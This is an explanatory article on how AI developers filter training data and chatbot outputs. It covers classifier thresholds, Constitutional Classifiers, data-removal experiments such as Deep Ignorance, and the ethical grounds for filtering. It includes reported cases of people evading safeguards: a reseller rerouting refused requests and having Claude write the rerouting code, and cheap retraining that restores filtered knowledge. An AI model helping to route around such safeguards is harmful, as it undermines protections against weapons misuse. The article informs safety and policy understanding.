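# Filtering AI training data and model outputs: justification and external scrutiny

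## How AI developers filter training data and answers

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous collection of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies that build them filter at two points. Before training, a rule or program called a data filter removes material from the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. Once the public is using the model, an output filter checks requests and answers and stops or redirects some of them. Some filtering is routine cleanup, such as removing spam. Some targets pornography, private information or abuse, and some targets knowledge that could help a person make a weapon. Rathi and Radford note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that most of the leading developers do at least basic data filtering for safety.

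### From web page to training data

A page about pesticides on a hobby gardener's website most likely reaches an AI developer through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI on its model of the same name, describes what happens next. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents.

The Olmo 3 team first checked each page's address against a blocklist, a list of words or web addresses used to decide which texts to remove. Its list covered spam and adult sites. Simple rules then removed pages that were very short, very long, repetitive or not in English, or that contained too many symbols or too few letters. Together these steps removed 84.6% of the documents. The team then deleted duplicates, keeping one copy of each text, which reduced the pool from about 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

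The remaining pages go to classifiers, which are small automated models that score how likely a text is to belong to some category. The Olmo team used one classifier to sort pages into 24 topics, including "Politics" and "Adult Content", and another to score quality. It then decided how much to draw from each topic and each band of quality. The quality classifier was trained on chatbot conversations and question-and-answer text as good examples and a sample of ordinary web pages as bad ones, so a page scores well if it resembles the good examples. About 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those collected, contributed to the training run.

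Many developers filter out objectionable or dangerous content. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), from a Chinese team, describes blocking known malicious sites and running a dedicated classifier for sensitive material. Such filters work in two different ways, and Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited examples of both in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026). One example is a list of sexual vocabulary that Google applied to the data for its T5 model, which removes a text after a single match, whatever the context. Another is a toxicity classifier trained on online comments with human labels. It gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which removal begins. Hazard classifiers work the same way but target other content, such as text bearing on biological weapons in the Deep Ignorance experiments of 2025.

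Developers usually remove the whole document. Rathi and Radford tested a filter that hides only the unwanted tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model still learns from the rest. On the pesticide page, it might hide two sentences on how the poison works and leave the advice on greenfly.

Filtering decisions are mostly made by the engineers who assemble the data, and they take many of their methods from earlier projects. The Olmo team followed the recipe of an earlier open project, DCLM, with small changes. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, used DCLM's quality classifier with an extremely low threshold so that it would remove only noise. *FLUX* (2026), a report on another data pipeline, describes the core design of existing pipelines as "largely homogeneous". One team's rule of thumb can therefore affect many models, and it may work badly on some material.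 The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a standard set of quality rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the text from science, code and mathematics pages already selected for training, presumably because rules that count symbols treat formulas and code as junk.

### From request to answer

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot how nerve agents affect the body. The model itself may refuse, a behavior developers train after pretraining by using examples of how to respond. Output filters are separate programs around the model. An input classifier scores the request, and an output classifier scores the answer, often while the model is still writing it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two do not share blind spots.

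Meta and Alibaba publish classifiers of this kind for others to use. Meta's Llama Guard sorts text into fourteen risk categories from the company's usage policy. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics. It also has a third verdict, "controversial", for cases that depend on context or policy.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that running a second large model over every conversation can double the cost. They instead use a probe, a very small classifier that takes as input the numbers the main model already computes while processing a request. In their design for detecting help with cyberattacks, a low score lets the request through and a high score flags it. Only cases with uncertain scores in between, about 8% in one setting they tested, go to a larger model. Google now uses probes in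 the public version of Gemini. OpenAI also works in tiers. According to its report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that judges text directly against a written policy, smaller and faster classifiers select what the slower internal version examines.

If no classifier flags the exchange, the student gets an answer. If one does, the developer can block the exchange or use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic relies heavily on fallbacks for Claude Fable 5 and its successors. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged questions on biology and chemistry go to Claude Opus 5, and those on offensive hacking techniques go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning rather than sending them to another model. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored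 memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

More senior people in the company make the decisions at this stage. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on the safeguards for dangerous capabilities, and the leadership decides whether they are good enough for launch. Businesses that build products on Claude also have a small say, because fallback is off for them until they turn it on.

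### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Filters make two kinds of error. A false positive is acceptable material that a filter catches. In June 2026, for example, a user of Fable 5 was moved to a weaker model after asking "What is protein?", as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A false negative is restricted material that a filter misses. The number of each depends on the threshold, which is the score above which the filter catches a text. Suppose a classifier for chemical-weapons material gives ten texts the following scores, where 0 means almost certainly harmless and 1 means almost certainly restricted.

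| Text | Restricted? | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for lentil soup | no | 0.02 | correct | correct | correct |
| School lesson on acids | no | 0.15 | correct | correct | correct |
| News story on a weapons treaty | no | 0.35 | correct | correct | correct |
| Forum post, in slang, on buying a banned ingredient | yes | 0.44 | false negative | false negative | correct |
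| History of gas attacks in the First World War | no | 0.48 | correct | correct | false positive |
| Pesticide patent | no | 0.62 | correct | false positive | false positive |
| Plan for large-scale nerve agent production | yes | 0.67 | false negative | correct | correct |
| Hospital guide to treating nerve agent poisoning | no | 0.71 | correct | false positive | false positive |
| Notes on purifying a nerve agent | yes | 0.83 | correct | correct | correct |
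| Instructions for making a nerve agent | yes | 0.96 | correct | correct | correct |

At a threshold of 0.8, the filter keeps every acceptable text but misses half of the restricted ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches all the restricted texts but also removes half of the acceptable ones. The restricted forum post, which is full of slang, scores lower than the acceptable war history, so no threshold can sort all ten texts correctly without a better classifier.

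Choosing the threshold means deciding how bad each error is. Kramár and colleagues do this openly: they minimize a weighted sum of the two error rates, and false alarms on ordinary traffic carry the most weight. A developer more worried about catastrophe would weight it the other way. The same tension shows up in trained refusals, which have no single dial. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra handled 99.8% of the severe prompts safely, against 94.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, while needless refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. (These are test prompts, so neither figure describes everyday use.)

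When dangerous requests are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can stop more harmless requests than dangerous ones. If 100 requests in a million are dangerous, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.05% will stop about 500 harmless requests and at most 100 dangerous ones.

### Building a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic turns a policy into a filter. The process starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what is permitted and what is not. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications but prohibits acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category. The researchers add translated and rephrased versions of these, along with a pool of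 harmless text, and train two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. After every token, the answer classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the text off, even mid-sentence, if its score crosses the threshold. To change the policy, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

The researchers chose the combination of thresholds for the two classifiers that caught the most harmful requests in a test set while keeping false positives under fixed limits. One limit was half a percentage point of extra false positives on longer chats from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

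Sharma and colleagues tuned an early prototype filter to be strict, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested, and increased the computing needed to produce answers by 23.7%. With a wider constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

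In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system to use less computation. A probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which assesses the question and answer together. The final score combines the probe's and classifier's scores. The system ran in the background on real traffic for a month and flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the system adds roughly 1% more computation and describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system.

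The comparison somewhat overstates the new design's advantage. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older two-classifier system, it refused 0.073% of traffic, and a more compute-intensive intermediate design refused 0.036%. Most of the improvement since 2025 therefore cannot come from the probe. Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes every request the system flagged, whether harmful or not.

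### How the two stages differ

A developer can repair an output filter quickly. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, including probably harmless ones, to leave a wide safety margin around the dangerous material. By August 2026 it had rewritten the constitution, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that fallbacks on biology fell by about 85% in testing. Data filtering, by contrast, happens before the base model is built. Building the base model took over 90% of the computing behind Olmo 3, so a developer who regrets a removal must repeat most of the work or teach the missing material afterwards.

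Users can notice an output filter if the developer lets them. Fable users see a notice when the model switches, and a label on the answer. According to Anthropic's billing guide, programmers who use Claude receive a code identifying the classifier responsible for a block, so they can tell it from the model's own refusal. Developers can choose not to disclose such measures. Anthropic first planned to weaken Fable's answers on building rival models without telling anyone, but dropped the plan after protests. With a data filter, users see no notice or block, only worse answers. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their token-filtered models still replied to health questions, but with answers about ten times less correct than those of an unfiltered model.

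A gap in the training data is also the same for every user, whether a virologist or someone who intends harm, but output filters and refusals can vary by account. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk and tighter rules to users it believes are under 18. Anthropic considers "account trust signals" for its Opus models, and it runs verification programs through which security professionals and life scientists can get looser filters. A developer would have to train and maintain two models to vary data filtering in a similar way.

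The advantage shifts to filtering training data once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then download, run and retrain it. Llama Guard is a separate program, so whoever runs a Llama model can leave it out, and further training can remove the model's refusals. Knowledge that was filtered out of the training data is harder to restore. In Rathi and Radford's tests, filtered models withstood deliberate retraining about ten times better than models that had learned the material and then gone through a leading "unlearning" method meant to erase it. But someone with the missing texts and enough computing power can still teach a filtered model the material.

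## Removing dangerous knowledge: the argument and the experiments

The strongest reason for filtering is to avoid helping people make weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Some true information is dangerous to spread, such as a reliable way to make a deadly virus more contagious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The problem is older than language models, and it was central to the dispute over publishing experiments on H5N1 bird flu. But a model can do things a journal article can't, such as explain the material to a beginner and help when an experiment goes wrong.

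The argument for removing such material from training data has four premises:

1. Some of the knowledge in a model gives real uplift towards mass harm. Uplift is the help a model gives a wrongdoer beyond what other sources already offer.
2. Removing that knowledge from the training data keeps the model from having it.
3. Removal costs little elsewhere.
4. Nothing less restrictive works as well.

The argument needs all four premises. If removal does not work, for instance, it burdens honest users without hindering the weapon maker. But the first premise can be fairly weak because the possible harm is large. A one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people is 1,000 expected deaths, and many people would accept some inconvenience to avoid that.

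### Uplift in practice

Much of the public evidence on real use comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which biologists used Claude for research that could also serve a weapons program. Anthropic says no company had published such evidence before.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. They presented the work as civilian but planned to do it at a military research institute. The request came through a reseller that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. When Claude refused a request, the reseller's software sent it to a competitor's model.

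In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used two of the weakest models, which Anthropic judged gave limited, mostly clerical help. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, covering the central hypothesis, experimental design, dosing and statistics. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the classifiers did not block the draft. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which the classifiers mostly did not flag because they are designed to target known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

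Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the work could serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

These findings show that scientists with ties to foreign states want American models for sensitive work and will go to some trouble to get them, but not that anyone came closer to a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet program Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

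To measure uplift directly, a researcher would compare people who have the model with similar people who have only textbooks and a search engine. Anthropic's cases include no such comparison, and the company instead estimated uplift by reading the exchanges. Its laboratory tests are also inconclusive for current models. The tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance. It cites this uncertainty as its reason for launching Claude Fable 5 with a broad biology filter. The first premise is therefore a possibility that developers cannot rule out, and the argument for acting on it rests mainly on the size of the potential harm.

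The cases also show that a model can help by supplying facts or by doing work. A beginner may lack facts. The scientists in Anthropic's report already had the literature and, in some cases, a laboratory, and they used Claude mostly for drafting, planning and data analysis. Filtering the training data removes facts, so it affects beginners much more directly than it affects such scientists.

### Deep Ignorance

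In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether removing dangerous knowledge from training data works. The team came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models learned from unfiltered text and others from text with certain biology content removed.

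To build the filter, the team started with the scientific papers behind WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons. They had another language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. The resulting blocklist had 6,178 terms. Many of them, such as "coronaviruses", "antimicrobial surfaces" and "firefly luciferase" (a glowing protein that laboratories use as a marker), also appear in ordinary biology. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific and instructional text.

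The stronger version of the filter deleted everything it flagged. A weaker version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase and restored nearly half of them. Even the most compute-intensive version of the pipeline added less than 1% to training compute.

The team chose to remove too much rather than too little. On labeled test documents, the blocklist flagged 98% of the material it was meant to catch, but only 44 to 58% of what it flagged was such material. The classifier's threshold was also very low, at about 0.01. When the team tried a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of documents in the main phase. So the classifier rated roughly eight out of nine documents that the blocklist flagged in that phase as more likely harmless than not.

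WMDP-Bio's questions are harmless, but they cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as which virus can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The test was also easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two versions that were harder to game. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question, which left 868. For the second, which had 1,076 questions, they didn't show the model the list of options and instead measured the probability it gave each answer separately.

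| Filter | Hazard test, options shown | Hazard test, options hidden | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | |

The filtered models did no better than guessing, or barely better, when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from general tricks for multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology. The unfiltered model was also far from expert, so the experiment removed a fairly modest amount of knowledge.

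The team then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on the papers the test was based on, for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards of this type. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

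In a University of Oxford announcement, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The results don't support a claim this strong, because the scores improved with retraining and nobody tested dangerous capabilities directly.

### When the user supplies the knowledge

Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract because they could still read a scientific text and reason about it, even though they had not learned the facts in training. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts this way, so the two methods complement each other. No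 combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts.

This matters more now than it did in 2025, because many models can search the web and fetch the papers themselves. The team argued in a footnote that such a model gives little uplift, since a person could use the same search engine directly. The paper's lead author has changed his mind. O'Brien (2026) writes on the forum LessWrong that he knows how to program and still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments day and night. A weapon maker who already has the right papers could also benefit from that kind of help. O'Brien now worries that the 2025 paper gave "a too rosy picture" and that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution.

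Readers of O'Brien's original announcement raised the related objection that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing facts from the chemistry and biology it still knows. A question about bombs could be rephrased as one about compact devices that release a lot of energy quickly. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove general science or weaken the model's reasoning, and either would make the model much less useful. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were probably too weak to test this objection, which becomes more serious as models improve at research.

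The team also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had a model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added the results to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised scores on the hazard test. The researchers suspect that even the false papers made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

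The *Deep Ignorance* filter deleted whole documents, while Rathi and Radford's filter hides only the unwanted tokens. Even short passages can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional scraps of it in the English web pages used for training.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models this small contain too little knowledge of weapons to measure a difference. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. At every setting they tried, token filtering reduced biology knowledge less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

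The researchers express the effect as a compute slowdown, which compares the computing used to train the filtered model with the computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest model size, the unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth as much computing to match the model trained with token filtering, and about one thirtieth as much to match the one trained with document filtering. Both effects grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance.

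Token filtering made it easier to teach models to refuse medical questions, although one might expect a model without medical knowledge to have trouble recognizing them. After the same refusal training, token-filtered models refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models did, and they still answered other questions normally. By contrast, the model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

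The method depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and removing more text, but the model then gets somewhat worse at everything. Only a larger training run makes up for that loss.

### The price of putting the knowledge back

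The 7,000-fold figure describes a model at the end of pretraining. Restoring the missing ability may take far less effort than one might expect from that figure. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a stand-in and trained models of up to a billion parameters. They removed the 20% of the text whose documents were most medical, then measured how much retraining the models needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers. Their largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, after document filtering and about 230,000 after token filtering.

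Glarou and Jaggi's own method, DETER, adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one larger step in the opposite direction, using the most medical of the removed documents, so the model gets worse at predicting them. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model, so DETER may work even better on models larger than those tested. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and every method Glarou and Jaggi tried failed within the amount of retraining they tested.

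These numbers seem hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where 300 million tokens did not fully restore the lost scores. Much of the difference is probably due to what the teams measured. Glarou and Jaggi mainly measure how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, and a model can improve at that by picking up vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on factual questions. When retraining ended, the DETER models still scored lower on medical questions than the models with filtering alone. Models therefore seem to recover a field's style faster than its facts, which matter more to a weapon maker.

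Developers already exclude some data when training biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by training protein models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

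The filter was selective. In one test, the models predicted how a mutation changes what a protein does, which could help someone design a vaccine or a more harmful virus. The unfiltered models became much better at this for viral proteins as they grew from the smallest to the largest size. The filtered models made only 36% of that gain, but 99% of the unfiltered models' gain on other proteins. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while filtering made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. In general, filtering reduced performance most where the unfiltered model had been best.

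Retraining on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that anyone with suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. This is somewhat overstated, since the retrained models had not fully caught up. They consider their result a possible information hazard and withheld their models, the filtered data and the retraining code.

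At these prices, the remaining obstacles are finding the right texts and knowing how to retrain a model. Finding the texts is no obstacle for protein models, because viral protein sequences are mostly public, but it might be for language models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP tests and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. Filtering may therefore stop a beginner who downloads a model and asks it questions, but it is much less likely to stop a state laboratory. Once a skilled person has restored the removed knowledge to an open-weight model, they can also publish that model for beginners to use.

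### Stand-ins and real hazards

In all of these experiments, the researchers removed harmless related knowledge, about medicine or viral proteins in general, instead of the dangerous knowledge that the argument is about. They did this partly for safety and partly because small models have no dangerous abilities to lose. Whether the results carry over to dangerous knowledge depends on how it differs from these substitutes.

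Real hazards may be easier to filter than medicine, which is a huge subject that appears all over the web. The crucial details of weapon making are presumably rare, so a filter has fewer documents to find and a model has fewer chances to learn from the ones it misses. But real hazards may also be harder to filter, because a developer has to decide which facts are dangerous, whereas O'Brien and colleagues could use a ready-made test to decide what to remove. Some of the most useful facts may also appear in papers that look harmless. Rathi and Radford make a similar point, noting that their classifier identifies text about a subject, but a model may gain an ability from text that never mentions that subject.

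It is also unclear whether these results hold for much larger models. The largest of these models had 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. So far, filtering has become more effective as models grow, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from a search result. As a share of pretraining, Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less retraining to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues' larger protein models needed more.

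These experiments show only that filtered models answer fewer questions correctly or predict certain texts less well, which doesn't establish that the models are less useful for doing harm. Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as facts, and a model that fails a biology quiz might still help with several of those. To show that filtering improves safety, an experiment would have to find that people using a filtered model get less far on a realistic task than people using an unfiltered one.

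### What removal costs elsewhere

Filtering barely lowers performance on the usual benchmarks. The stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the average on general tests by half a percentage point, and the version with a classifier in the final phase raised it by nearly two. In the protein models, performance outside viruses hardly changed. Researchers did find some damage when they tested the subject closest to the filtered material. Rathi and Radford report a slight loss in biology, and Glarou and Jaggi's models lost more in biology than in general knowledge.

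The general tests in *Deep Ignorance* covered everyday reasoning, reading comprehension, and school and college subjects. They cannot detect many of the likely losses, such as a reduced ability to advise a hospital on an outbreak or help a laboratory with a vaccine. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

When medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, the filtered models could no longer answer ordinary health questions. The researchers count this as success because medicine was the target, but it is also a loss of useful knowledge. Real hazards overlap with useful knowledge too. As Anthropic notes, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom that makes blood pressure crash, and making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. The case for a filter rests on the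 deaths it is expected to prevent, but a filter could also cause deaths. If removing virology from a widely used model delayed a treatment for the next pandemic even slightly, many people could die. The experiments support the third premise for knowledge far from the target, but leave it mostly unresolved for closely related knowledge, the area in which the people who need that knowledge work.

### Alternatives for closed and open models

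Whether a less restrictive measure would be enough depends on how the developer releases the model. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's service, so the developer can screen requests and answers, look for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. In the bird flu case, the classifiers kept the researcher from using the stronger models, and Anthropic did not have to remove virology knowledge for everyone else. These controls are less restrictive than deleting the knowledge because a developer can make exceptions for people with a good reason to ask.

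But such controls can fail. After Anthropic banned the reseller in the chikungunya case, the operator returned within days under new identities and had Claude write much of the code for sending blocked requests elsewhere. Controls can also fail by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged chats. Anthropic later had a model check every user message from the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all of them came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Data filtering could still be a useful backup for a closed model, because a gap in the training data can't be switched off by mistake.

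A developer could also combine the two. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the general public and a complete one for trusted users, and they found that a developer could add the missing material later without retraining from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, so they propose a simpler approach in which the developer could give only verified scientists access to a database of the removed papers. Anthropic has also concluded that classifiers are not enough for advanced biology, because they cannot detect a user's intent, and that it will have to limit some abilities to trusted users.

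Developers of open-weight models lose these options because users can remove the safeguards and the developers cannot recall the copies. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where people use a model exclusively through interfaces the developer monitors. The main alternative to filtering is then to keep the weights private, which is more restrictive because it denies researchers and small companies the whole model. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for open-weight models.

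The second premise is weakest for open-weight models, because their users can retrain them. Outsiders cannot freely retrain a closed model, so the gap in its knowledge lasts, but its developer has less drastic tools available. O'Brien now holds that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models. He thinks a robust solution must also stop them from learning the target knowledge later or reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt, and that this needs new science. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data so that attackers have nothing to retrain with, though this would restrict scientists as well as AI users.

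Developers of large open-weight models have started to limit dangerous capabilities, but their methods may be weaker than data filtering. In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the model shares its predecessor's base model and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot reduced the hacking ability during that later training, the base model still contains whatever it learned about hacking, and retraining has usually undone safeguards of that type within a few hundred steps.

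## Other grounds: law, offence, quality, model behavior, commerce and politics

Most filtering is done for reasons unrelated to weapons. Developers also remove or block material because it is illegal, private, offensive or badly written, because it might teach a model to misbehave or would help a competitor, or because a government wants it removed. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

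The harm principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers a way to compare these grounds. Under this principle, society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good and other people's disapproval are not sufficient reasons. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later separated harm from offence, most fully in *Offense to Others* (1985). He defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, such as their health, property or reputation, and offence as an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust or embarrassment, which is caused by others and usually passes. Feinberg thought offence could sometimes justify a legal restriction, but only after weighing its intensity, how easily people can avoid it and whether they chose to be exposed to it. The case for restricting an offensive book is therefore weak, since readers can avoid the offence by closing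 the book.

Both philosophers were writing about coercion. A company that leaves something out of its own product does not coerce anyone in the usual sense, so the harm principle can't determine what it may do. But the principle is still a good way to judge how much useful material is worth losing for a given reason.

### Illegal and private material

Child sexual abuse images are the clearest case for filtering. LAION-5B is a public list of about 5.85 billion web links to images with captions, published in 2022 by the German nonprofit LAION. Stability AI used parts of it to train early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected abuse images among the links, and outside organizations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. LAION had already tried to filter out illegal material. It withdrew the dataset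 and in August 2024 published a new version without 2,236 links that matched child-protection organizations' lists.

Filtering out images of child sexual abuse protects the children in them, because copying and viewing the images harms those children again. It also makes a model less likely to learn to produce new ones. The filter is unusually easy to check because child-protection organizations keep digital fingerprints of known images, which an outsider can compare with a dataset to count the matches. Images that nobody has reported yet are much harder to find. A false positive removes only one picture out of billions, so a developer can remove anything doubtful with little loss.

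Personal data is a less extreme case. A model that has learned a private person's address may reveal it to a stranger. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to output one person's name, email address, phone number and postal address. Repeating that kind of test on a filtered model would show whether a privacy filter works. The filter should remove only what it must to protect privacy. It should catch a private person's phone number but not every name, because that would remove most writing about history.

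Other filters can affect privacy by accident. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that web pages rated as high quality had more personal names than other pages but fewer email addresses and phone numbers.

### Offensive text

Toxicity filters are meant to stop a model from producing insults, threats and obscenity. They serve users, the groups such text targets and the developer's reputation. Some toxic text, such as a threat sent to its victim, does real harm. But users never read the training data, so a slur there does not offend them. Filtering training data for toxicity is therefore justified only if it improves what the model later writes.

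Longpre and colleagues tested this in a project that trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They scored web pages with a toxicity classifier called Perspective and tried thresholds that removed between 2% and 39% of the text. Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at recognizing toxicity, an ability that online platforms need for moderation. At the strictest setting, average performance on unrelated question-answering tasks fell by 2.7%, perhaps just because the models had less text to learn from. Removing the *least* toxic pages instead produced the models that recognized toxicity best.

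People rarely use a model straight after pretraining, though, and later training can make its output less toxic. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with a billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

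| Training data | No correction | Prompt asking for respect | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 29.1 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

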